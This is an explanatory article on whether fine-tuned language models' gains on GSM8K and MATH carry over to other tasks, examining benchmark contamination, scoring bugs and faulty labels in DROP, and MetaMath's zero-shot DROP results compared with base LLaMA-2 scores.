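# Do gains on math benchmarks reflect real generalisation? Zero-shot transfer tests for fine-tuned language models

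## Math benchmarks, fine-tuning and four ways a score can mislead

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Researchers measure what it can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two especially popular benchmarks for mathematics are GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Further training on similar problems can raise a model's scores on both several times over, but this does not necessarily make the model several times better at reasoning with numbers. Some researchers therefore test how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

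The question matters because people treat a benchmark score as a measure of an ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that match the reference exactly. Researchers observe only the task and the metric, and infer the phenomenon from them. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but were more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Just over half of the papers they reviewed (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

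Psychologists have a standard check for this sort of inference, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to language models. If the math benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a test of geography or history trivia. If these patterns don't hold, there is little reason to call what the benchmarks measure mathematical skill.

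### GSM8K and MATH

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Paid contractors wrote the problems, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example from the training questions: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? She sold 48 / 2 = 24 in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72.

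The set has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, according to *MetaMath* by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), a later paper on training models for math. Cobbe and colleagues tried to avoid problems built from a common template, because a high test score means very little if the test questions differ from the training questions only in names and numbers.

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. There is one pair with two yellows and there are six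 pairs with two different colours, so the answer is 7.

For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of a handful of university students one hour to solve 20 test problems. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Models in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the test set, but those results are now outdated.

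Both benchmarks grade only the final answer. A program extracts it and compares it with the reference, and on MATH it also accepts some equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. This makes scoring easy, but a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, and still get the point.

### From base model to math model

Developers start from a base model, a language model that has had general training on text (pretraining) but no fine-tuning for a task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on example questions with written solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the ones a checker marks correct.

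Most math models write out their intermediate steps before the final answer, a format known as chain of thought, which can change scores a lot. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on GSM8K. It solved 20.6% of the test questions when it wrote out the steps, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer alone. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues found the reverse on MATH. Their models did worse when they wrote a solution first, presumably because the problems were so far beyond them that most of the written steps were wrong.

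The effect of fine-tuning is larger still. LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, scores 14.6% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the GSM8K training questions raises its score to 41.6%. Yu and colleagues used a much larger set of questions derived from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and their model, MetaMath-7B, scored 66.5%. On MATH, the base model scores 2.5% and MetaMath-7B scores 19.8%. Chance in the choice of test questions cannot explain the GSM8K gain, because a score of 66.5% on 1,319 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The gain on the benchmark is real, but researchers disagree about which abilities it reflects.

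Testers also have to choose between few-shot and zero-shot prompts. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give, while a zero-shot prompt leaves them out. Yu and colleagues tested MetaMath on GSM8K with a zero-shot prompt that only asked for step-by-step thinking, but the model had already trained on hundreds of thousands of GSM8K-like examples and hardly needed more in the prompt. A stricter definition of "zero-shot" also rules out training on the test's own task, and only a test that meets this definition provides evidence about generalisation.

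### How far the test lies from the training data

A benchmark is in-domain for a model if its questions come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its data differ from the fine-tuning data in source, form or task. The second definition covers a great deal of ground. For a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's training questions, the range looks roughly like this:

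| What changes | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Only the individual questions | GSM8K's test questions (in-domain) |
| The source and the difficulty; the subject stays the same | MATH |
| The task; the skill stays the same | Reading-comprehension questions whose answers take some arithmetic, as in the dataset DROP |
| Both the task and the skill | Geography trivia |

Success on MATH and success on geography trivia would both count as OOD generalisation, but they would support very different conclusions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found no real agreement in the wider literature on which kind of generalisation matters. It distinguishes six types, including generalisation across tasks, domains and languages, and separately records how the data shift and when in training or testing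 the shift occurs.

As used above, "out-of-distribution" means only that a test is far from the fine-tuning data. The test can still be close to something in the pretraining data, which for many models nobody outside the developer has seen.

### Four things "benchmark hacking" can mean

Yu and colleagues concluded from a test on DROP that MetaMath does not suffer from "benchmark hacking" on GSM8K and MATH. The phrase has no agreed definition. Broadly, it means anything that raises a benchmark score more than it improves the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and at least four different practices fit that description.

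Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Everybody agrees that it breaks the rules of benchmarking. It can happen without bad intent, because test sets are on public websites and developers pretrain on enormous quantities of web text. Bean and colleagues expect it even from developers who act in good faith.

Near-copy training means fine-tuning on many variants of the benchmark's own training questions. For example, Yu and colleagues built MetaMath's training set by using GPT-3.5-Turbo to turn just under 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH into 395,000 examples, about 26 for each original. In one original, James buys five 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound, and the solver must find what he paid ($110). One variant rewords the question. Another gives the total of $110 and replaces the number of packs with x, and the solver must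 find x. Other examples keep the question but add new solutions.

Training on variations of GSM8K's training questions is allowed, but the same process produced the test questions. A model trained on two dozen versions of each training question may have learned the habits of GSM8K's writers along with the arithmetic, and those habits don't help with questions written by other people.

Test-task training is looser, in that a model trains on the kind of question and answer format that a benchmark uses, but not on its test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say that it "is not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped the runners who did it and which the organisers never banned. Developers may also do it unintentionally, since choosing among mixtures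 of pretraining text by their benchmark results in effect prepares the model for those benchmarks. This becomes a problem when comparing models, because one may have had far more of this preparation than another.

Near-copy training and test-task training are hard to tell apart. To train models on GSM8K's task, for example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the MetaMath examples together with another collection of math problems. The gain from near-copies might be narrower, limited to problems from the same source, whereas practice at a task should help with any word problems of the same general form.

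Finally, test-set selection means choosing among models, checkpoints (saved stages of one training run) or methods by their scores on the test set. No test question enters the training data, but if a developer trains thirty versions and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Many people do this even though it breaks a textbook rule. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) names the language models BERT and RoBERTa among the cases where developers selected and reported on the same data.

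Fregonara and colleagues also measured how much selecting settings on the test set inflates scores. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, trying 30 settings at a time, and compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Selecting on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. On the image benchmarks, the two methods picked the same model more than 40% of the time. Rankings barely changed as long as everyone selected in the same way.

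That is fairly reassuring, although these were small classification models and none of the tests involved math. Some math tests are tiny. AIME'24 is an extreme case, with only 30 competition problems, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. Across the three math tests in that study, changing only the random seed of the evaluation gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Reporting the best of several runs on such a test can therefore raise a score a lot through luck alone. GSM8K and MATH have thousands of questions, so luck affects their scores much less.

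Selection can also distort scores more when the stakes are higher or the feedback is richer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, let a few large companies test many private versions and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, picking the best of just 10 versions added around 100 points to the top rating. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) built attacks that used only the feedback from a hidden test set. They found it easier to produce a false winner when the benchmark reported several task scores instead of one, but they leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that developers might be targeting with their ability on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant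 sign of gaming, though this does not rule out gaming by any particular model's developer.

### Splitting a score gap into three parts

Researchers in image recognition worried about overused test sets well before anyone fine-tuned a language model on GSM8K, and they left behind a useful piece of bookkeeping. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Write *S* for the old test set and *D* for the whole population of examples that it samples, and write *S′* and *D′* for the new test set and its population. If *L* is the share of examples that a model gets wrong, then

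$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L_S − L_D is the adaptivity gap, which measures how much the old test set overstates the model's performance because somebody fitted the model to its examples. L_D − L_D′ is the distribution gap, the effect of a change in the data. The remaining term, L_D′ − L_S′, is sampling error on the new test set, which Recht and colleagues put at about one percentage point for their 10,000 new ImageNet images.

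Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set, far more than sampling error allows. A single model's results can't separate the effect of adaptivity from that of the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from about a decade of research. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and about 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, whereas overfitting from years of reuse should have made the later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the distribution gap caused the fall, although the comparison would miss a form of overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

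Recht and colleagues had tried to avoid a distribution gap by matching the new images to the old ones on how often human annotators agreed with an image's label, using around ten annotators per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method made the new set harder than intended. With so few annotators, the measured agreement rates were noisy, and a candidate image with a high rate was more likely to owe it to chance than an original ImageNet image with the same rate. After a correction for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

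Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did the same for text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They used SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. More than 100 models scored about as well on fresh Wikipedia paragraphs as before, again showing no sign of an adaptivity gap. On paragraphs from other sources, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, dropped by 3.8 points for New York Times articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. People who answered the same questions lost at most 3.0 points, so the new texts were not simply much harder to read.

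The split helps to sort the four kinds of benchmark hacking, which do not all belong to the same part of it. Contamination and test-set selection belong to the adaptivity gap because they tie a model to particular test questions, so fresh questions from the same source should expose them. The image and SQuAD results suggest that reusing a test set does less harm than textbook warnings imply. They are less reassuring about contamination, because a model pretrained on much of the web has had chances to see test questions, unlike a model trained on a fixed set of labelled images.

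Near-copy training and test-task training do not show up in the adaptivity gap, because a model that has thoroughly learnt GSM8K's style would also do well on new questions from the same source. Only a test on a different kind of data can show that its skill is narrow. As with ImageNet, however, a lower score on different data may also mean that the new questions are harder or that the answer format is unfamiliar. Recht and colleagues dealt with this problem by running many models on the same new test and comparing their results, and a transfer test for a math model needs similar comparisons.

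## The DROP dataset and how its answers are scored

To test transfer, Yu and colleagues evaluated MetaMath on DROP, short for Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs. Each DROP question comes with a passage from Wikipedia. Answering it usually takes a small operation on facts in the passage, such as subtracting one number from another or counting events. The meaning of a DROP score depends on the mix of questions and, to a surprising degree, on the program that marks the answers.

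### How the questions came about

For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched Wikipedia for passages that narrate a sequence of events and contain many numbers, because pilot runs had shown that it was easiest to write hard questions about these. Reports of American football games and history articles worked especially well. They also sampled passages of any kind with at least twenty numbers. In total, they collected about 7,000 passages, averaging roughly 200 words each.

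Crowd workers then wrote the questions. Each worker saw five random passages and had to write at least 12 questions with answers. An older reading system, BiDAF, ran in the background, and workers could submit only questions that it got wrong. BiDAF can only copy a stretch of text from the passage, so the rule pushed workers towards questions whose answers a reader has to work out. The rule made DROP hard for the systems of 2019, but the dataset may not be hard for current ones.

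DROP has 96,567 questions, divided into 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 for testing. All the questions about a passage are in the same set. Dua and colleagues kept the test answers private and scored submissions through a leaderboard, so testers often use the public development set, as the evaluation tool EvalScope does by default.

Dua and colleagues labelled 350 of the questions by hand with the operations needed to answer them. One question can need several operations, so the shares of questions needing each operation add up to more than 100%.

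| Operation | Share | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | A painting sold for $16.3 million; how far above its $12 million estimate was that? | 4,300,000 |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which of two named men was the professor who helped produce a musical? | Don Mueller |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Did Charles travel first to Castile or to Barcelona? | Castile |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? (also needs sorting) | John Kasay |
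| Addition | 11.7% | An army responded the day after 2 March 1992; on what date? | 3 March 1992 |
| Sorting | 11.7% | (see counting) | |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | A movement of 60,000 people shrank by 75%; how many were left? | 15,000 |

The remaining categories are lists of several names (6.0%), working out whom a phrase refers to (3.7%) and a mixed group (6.8%). In the training set, 66.1% of the answers are numbers, 12.2% are people's names and 1.5% are dates. The rest are other names and phrases.

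### A football question worked through

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reprints a DROP passage about a game between the Bengals and the Bears, with a question asking how many points the two teams scored in total in the second half. The passage doesn't state this number, but it gives the score at half-time (12-7 to the Bears) and at the end (33-7). The Bears therefore scored 33 − 12 = 21 points in the second half and the Bengals scored 7 − 7 = 0, for a total of 21.

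The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to find the four numerals it needs among the 24 in the passage, which include the length of every scoring play in yards. The solver could instead count the Bears' three touchdowns after half-time and multiply by seven, but it would have to know that a touchdown is worth six points and that the kick afterwards usually adds one.

Five of the 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested got this wrong. GPT-4o mini answered 18, the value of three touchdowns without the extra points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 33, the Bears' final score. Both models would very probably have answered correctly if given only the subtraction 33 − 12.

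### What DROP shares with GSM8K

By comparison, a GSM8K problem from a dataset page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, is about twenty words long, and the solver needs every quantity in it. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. Half of 2 is 1, so the answer is 2 + 1 = 3.

Both benchmarks require a model to extract quantities from ordinary prose, choose an operation and do simple arithmetic. This overlap makes DROP a reasonable transfer test for a math model. If fine-tuning on word problems improves reasoning with numbers, some of the improvement should carry over to questions about a football report.

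Much of what GSM8K and DROP test doesn't overlap, though. A GSM8K problem requires planning several steps in order, while a DROP question usually needs only a step or two. Very few DROP questions need anything beyond addition, subtraction and counting, and selection questions need no arithmetic. The main difficulty is finding the right facts in the passage. Dua and colleagues found that an answer depends on an average of 2.18 separate places in the passage, about 26 words apart, and that a fifth of the questions depend on three or more. They included simple numerical reasoning to force systems to understand the paragraph. Practice on GSM8K helps little with working out who "he" is, or with recognising that two sentences describe the same touchdown.

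In 2019, BERT, a language model that could only copy text from the passage, scored 70.1 on the development questions whose answer is a single piece of text and 14.8 on those whose answer is a number. Dua and colleagues built NAQANet by adding counting, addition and subtraction to a reading system, and it scored 64.6 on the text answers and 44.2 on the numbers. DROP's overall score combines these abilities, so anyone looking for gains in mathematics would learn more from the score on the number questions alone.

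### Exact match and F1

All these scores are F1 scores, one of DROP's two measures. The other, exact match, gives a point only if the model's answer is the same as the reference answer after some tidying, such as removing "the" and "a". F1's partial credit works as follows. If *P* is the set of words in the model's answer and *R* the set in the reference, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}$$

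DROP adds a rule of its own, that an answer with the wrong number scores zero however many other words match. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. For answers that are lists, the scorer pairs each item with one in the reference and averages the results. A few cases show the effect:

| Reference | Model's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Financial Report | Financial Report | 0 | 0.80 |
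| 21 | 21 points | 0 | 0.67 |
| 21 points | 20 points | 0 | 0 (0.50 without the number rule) |
| 21 | A reply of 40 different words, one of them "21" | 0 | 0.05 at most |

The number rule is sensible because it denies partial credit to an answer with the wrong number but the right unit. The last row is more troublesome, because a model that explains its reasoning can be right and still score almost nothing unless the tester first extracts the final answer from the reply. This especially affects math models, which learn to write out their steps.

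Dua and colleagues estimated human performance by answering 560 test questions themselves, and scored 94.1% on exact match and 96.4% on F1. They knew what form the answers should take, which other people and models may not. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, changed the spelling, date format or time format of correct answers without making them wrong, then ran the official scorer on them. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, and F1 from 100% to 77.2%. These estimates are very uncertain (the fall in F1 could be anywhere from 5 to 42 points), and most DROP answers are plain numbers, which such changes don't affect.

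### The leaderboard episode

A much larger failure came to light in late 2023, three weeks after Hugging Face added DROP to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of language models. The leaderboard ran the test using a widely shared program called the EleutherAI Harness. The vast majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, while one of Dua and colleagues' baselines had scored 8.6 without seeing the passages. The scores also bore little relation to the models' results on four other benchmarks, except for a few models that did well on both DROP and the others.

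The first fault was in how the scorer handled numbers. In one case the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", followed by a blank line and the beginning of a new passage about the 2011 census. The scorer then went through these steps:

1. It split the output into words at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break was not on its list, so "10", the blank line and "Passage:" stayed together as one word.
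2. It removed punctuation, which took away the colon.
3. It converted every word that it could read as a number into a standard form. The reference became "10.0", but the clump of "10" and "Passage" was not a number and stayed as it was.
4. It tidied up the remaining white space. The model's "10" was now a separate word, but too late for the conversion.
5. It compared the two sets of words. The model's set contained "10", the reference set contained "10.0", and the score was zero.

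Even if the scorer had recognised the "10", the answer would have earned an F1 of only 2/(7 + 1) = 0.25, because the model's output contained six other words that counted towards the score. The scoring does not explain why the model was writing about a census.

Hugging Face and Zeno, a team that builds tools for analysing model outputs, examined five models more closely and found two odd patterns. No model had got a single decimal answer right, and good models that wrote long outputs had lower scores. Both patterns pointed to the rule that ended an answer at the first full stop. The rule cut an answer of 12.25 to 12. Stronger models followed the format of the solved examples in the prompt, in which a new passage follows each answer. After answering, they began generating another passage and stopped only at the end of its first sentence, and this extra text lowered their scores.

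As a rough repair, the team cut each saved output at its first line break and rescored it. The new DROP scores correlated well with the other benchmarks, but this could not restore decimals that the program had already cut short. The team estimated that a proper repair would require rerunning more than half of the examples. A full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. Someone would also have to write a new version of the scoring first, because the Harness closely followed the official DROP code. The team removed DROP from the leaderboard until such a version existed.

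Even the number of questions processed at once could change the scores. In the forum thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user reported an F1 of 20.6 when the computer processed two questions at a time and 14.6 when it processed eight. The leaderboard team replied that it always processed one at a time and that such changes were known to affect tests in which models write free text. A DROP score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the stopping rule and the scorer, and scores from different set-ups may not be comparable.

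### Wrong labels

Some of DROP's reference answers are wrong. Vendrow and colleagues gave 250 randomly chosen DROP questions to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the reference. They rejected 41 questions as badly written or too open-ended and corrected the answers to another 6, together 19% of the sample. In GSM8K they rejected 26 questions out of 300. Both counts are lower limits, because the method misses faulty questions on which every model's answer matched the reference.

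The wrong labels often come from counting mistakes. One passage describes a battle that ended on September 29 and executions on October 10, which is 11 days later, but the reference answer is 12. Another describes a trade fair held from 17 to 22 November, which is 6 days, but the reference answer is 5.

The Hugging Face copy of DROP includes a passage with two contradictory reference answers. The passage lists the hostages whom the French handed over in place of their king, John II: two of his sons, an unstated number of princes and nobles, four Parisians, and two citizens from each of nineteen towns. One question asks how many citizens of these towns could be hostages, and its reference answer is 18, although 2 × 19 = 38. Another asks for the minimum number of hostages overall, and its reference answer is 44, which is 2 + 4 + 38. A model that correctly answers 38 and 44 is therefore marked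 wrong on the first question.

Vendrow and colleagues had to widen the list of acceptable answers for most of the questions they kept, for example by adding "one" where the reference was "1". According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, there were 177 such revisions among the 209 questions, and only six corrected an actual mistake. When Vendrow and colleagues scored the original questions, they had another model accept equivalent phrasings, but faults in the benchmark still accounted for 77% of the apparent errors.

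Some of the remaining errors don't involve numbers. One question asks which of two events happened second, and several models worked out the order correctly but then gave the first event. When Vendrow and colleagues generated 100 similar questions, three models got more than 85% of them wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Could models have seen DROP before?

DROP's passages are from Wikipedia, so nearly every language model was probably trained on many of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that an automatic search flagged more than 90% of the examples in DROP and two other reading benchmarks as possibly contaminated. OpenAI's researchers then inspected some of the overlaps by hand, and in every one the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 may have gained some background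 knowledge from those texts, but it could not have memorised the answers from them.

This is fairly reassuring for GPT-3 but much less so for its successors. DROP's training and development questions have been on the web with their answers since 2019, so more recent training data may include them. Developers are also allowed to put the training questions into a fine-tuning mixture. A DROP result for such a model would not be strictly zero-shot. Comparing a base model with a version of it fine-tuned only on math is safer, because both had the same pretraining.

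### Whether DROP can still separate models

At the top, it no longer can. *DeepSeek-V4*, a 2026 report from the Chinese laboratory of that name, compares three base models under identical settings:

| Base model | DROP (F1) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.6 | 90.8 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.7 | 92.6 | 64.5 |

The three DROP scores in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lie within half a point of each other, while the MATH scores differ by up to seven points. Some of the 11 points missing on DROP may reflect real mistakes, but a good part of them are probably unattainable because so many reference answers are faulty. On the questions cleaned by Vendrow and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 made no errors in early 2025 at its highest effort setting, and 16 of the 24 models made six or fewer.

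Among weaker models, GPT-4o mini made 13 errors on the same cleaned questions and Mistral Small made 25, about 12% of the 209. Judging by GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B, the base model for MetaMath-7B, is far weaker than either, so its DROP score should have plenty of room to rise or fall after fine-tuning.

If the 9,536 questions were independent, the sampling error on a score near 50% would be about one point either way. But there are about 16 questions per passage, and some are repeats. In the Hugging Face copy, one football passage has the same question about first-half points three times. The true margin is therefore somewhat wider, though still small compared with the score differences the scoring program can create. A five-point gap between two small models could reflect a difference in skill, or it could arise because one of them adds a few words after the number. The way to tell is to read a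 sample of the outputs, as the leaderboard team eventually did.

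## The zero-shot DROP test of MetaMath and what it rules out

Yu and colleagues tested MetaMath and several rival math models on DROP, and MetaMath scored highest at every model size. Whether this rules out benchmark hacking depends on how the models' training differed, because a model can lead on DROP for reasons unrelated to what produced its GSM8K score.

### How Yu and colleagues made MetaMath

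MetaMath's training set, MetaMathQA, contains four kinds of example. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model much stronger than LLaMA-2-7B, wrote the new questions and solutions.

| Kind of example | From GSM8K | From MATH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, new solution | 80,000 | 75,000 | 155,000 |
| Reworded question | 80,000 | 50,000 | 130,000 |
| Backward question, "self-verification" form | 40,000 | 15,000 | 55,000 |
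| Backward question, "FOBAR" form | 40,000 | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| All | 240,000 | 155,000 | 395,000 |

Yu and colleagues generated the new solutions by having GPT-3.5-Turbo answer each training question several times, with some randomness so that the solutions varied. They kept only those that reached the correct final answer.

Rewording is riskier, since a small change of phrase can change the problem. One example in MetaMath's prompt rewords a question about two sisters who ate 35 chocolates to say that they "both consumed 35 chocolates", which could mean 35 each. To catch such changes, MetaMath had GPT-3.5-Turbo solve every reworded question and kept only those where the answer matched the original one. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 76.3% of the reworded questions, against 80.7% of the originals, so most of the rewordings probably preserved the original problem.

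Both kinds of backward question replace a number with x and ask for its value, and they differ only in wording. In the problem about James's beef, the self-verification form states that he paid $110. The FOBAR (forward-backward reasoning) form still asks how much he paid, then adds that the answer is 110.

Most of the gain on GSM8K comes from the simplest kind of example, a new solution to an existing question. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K material alone, it scored 41.6% with the original solutions and 59.6% with GPT-3.5-Turbo's new solutions to the same questions. Adding the reworded questions raised the score to 60.6%, and adding the backward questions raised it to 64.4%.

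MetaMath trained the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) by full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, for three passes over the data. For the 70B model it used QLoRA, which needs less memory because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Every solution in the training set ends with "The answer is:" and the answer. On GSM8K and MATH, the scoring program reads only what follows those words.

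### The results on DROP

Yu and colleagues compared MetaMath with three other ways of training LLaMA-2 on math. The simplest, which they call SFT, uses only the original training questions and solutions. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), LLaMA models already trained on GSM8K generate more solutions, and the correct ones become new training data. The third method is WizardMath, whose developers used an OpenAI model to rewrite the GSM8K and MATH training questions into easier and harder ones, fine-tuned on the results, and then applied reinforcement learning with two models that graded the questions and the steps of the solutions (*WizardMath*, 2023). Yu and colleagues used an earlier version of WizardMath-7B that scored 54.9% on GSM8K, while a later version scores 84.1%.

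Yu and colleagues kept only the DROP questions with numerical answers because all these models specialise in math. They gave the models no solved examples and scored the answers by exact match.

| Size | Model | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 41.6 | 25.8 |
| 7B | RFT | 50.3 | 26.7 |
| 7B | WizardMath | 54.9 | 31.5 |
| 7B | MetaMath | 66.5 | 37.1 |
| 13B | WizardMath | 63.9 | 46.4 |
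| 13B | MetaMath | 72.3 | 49.5 |
| 70B | WizardMath | 81.6 | 63.1 |
| 70B | MetaMath | 82.3 | 72.3 |

Yu and colleagues point to the "large margin" at 7B and 13B and conclude that MetaMath "does not suffer a benchmark hacking on GSM8K and MATH".

Within each size, the models rank the same way on both benchmarks, as one would hope if GSM8K measures something general. But the gaps between models differ in size from one benchmark to the other. RFT beats SFT by 8.7 points on GSM8K but by only 0.9 on DROP. At 70B, MetaMath and WizardMath are nearly level on GSM8K, yet MetaMath leads by 9.2 points on DROP. If the same skill produced both scores, a large lead on one benchmark should usually go with a large lead on the other, so something else must also be affecting the DROP scores.

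### Chance is not the main problem

Sampling error can't account for most of this, though a precise calculation is impossible because Yu and colleagues give neither the DROP split they used nor the number of questions. Suppose they used the public development set. It has 9,536 questions, and if about 66% have numerical answers, as in the training set, that leaves *n* ≈ 6,300. The standard error of a score *p* is then

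$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.371 \times 0.629}{6300}} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 points for MetaMath-7B. For the difference between MetaMath-7B and WizardMath-7B it is about 0.8 points, so the 5.6-point gap is more than six standard errors wide. Questions about the same passage are not independent, but even if this doubled the standard error, the gap would still be more than three wide.

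At 13B, the 3.1-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors on the simple calculation and less than 2 on the cautious one, so "large margin" overstates the result. The gap between SFT and RFT could easily be due to chance. If Yu and colleagues used a sample of 500 questions, even the 7B gap between MetaMath and WizardMath would be just under 2 standard errors.

The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. A second MetaMath-7B trained on the same data in a different order would score somewhat differently. *Least but not Last* (2026), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning methods, reports four runs of LLaMA-2-7B for each method. The standard deviations on GSM8K were mostly around one point, except for one method whose training sometimes failed. DROP scores may vary more because the training doesn't target them directly, but a 5.6-point gap would still be hard to explain by chance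 variation between runs.

### The missing base model

Yu and colleagues did not test LLaMA-2 itself on DROP, which is the most important gap in the experiment. Their results show that MetaMath does better than other fine-tuned models, but not that fine-tuning improved performance on DROP.

Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3 includes DROP scores for the LLaMA-2 base models. These scores are very close to MetaMath's.

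| Size | Base LLaMA-2 (3-shot, F1, all questions) | WizardMath (zero-shot, exact match, numerical answers) | MetaMath (same test as WizardMath) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.9 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| 13B | 49.8 | 46.4 | 49.5 |
| 70B | 70.2 | 63.1 | 72.3 |

Taken at face value, these figures would mean that fine-tuning on 395,000 math examples left MetaMath's DROP score roughly unchanged, while WizardMath's training lowered its score by 3 to 7 points. MetaMath would then have outscored its rivals because its score dropped less than theirs.

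But the figures are not like for like, and the differences pull in opposite directions:

- Meta put three solved examples in the prompt. Without them, a base model's score would probably be lower.
- Meta used F1, which is more lenient than exact match for text answers but makes almost no difference for numbers.
- Meta's score covers text answers as well as numbers. Systems in 2019 did much worse on the numbers, but this may not hold for LLaMA-2.
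- The math models write out their steps. Meta's model card marks chain-of-thought prompts on other benchmarks but not on DROP, so the base models probably answered directly.

The last difference can have a large effect on scores. In *Learn Like Humans* (2026), gpt-3.5-turbo scored 65.2 on DROP with a plain prompt and 78.8 when asked to think step by step, both times using the paper's own prompting method. If LLaMA-2 benefited even half as much from writing out its steps, its score could rise above MetaMath's, but removing the three solved examples could drop it far below MetaMath's.

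Published DROP scores for the same base model vary widely. *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) reports 31.57, measured with a testing program called InstructEval. *AlpaGasus* (2023), which used the same program, ran DROP with three solved examples, as Meta did. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also used three examples and F1, but reports only 7.7. *LoRA Land* (2024) used ROUGE, another measure of overlapping words, and reports 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

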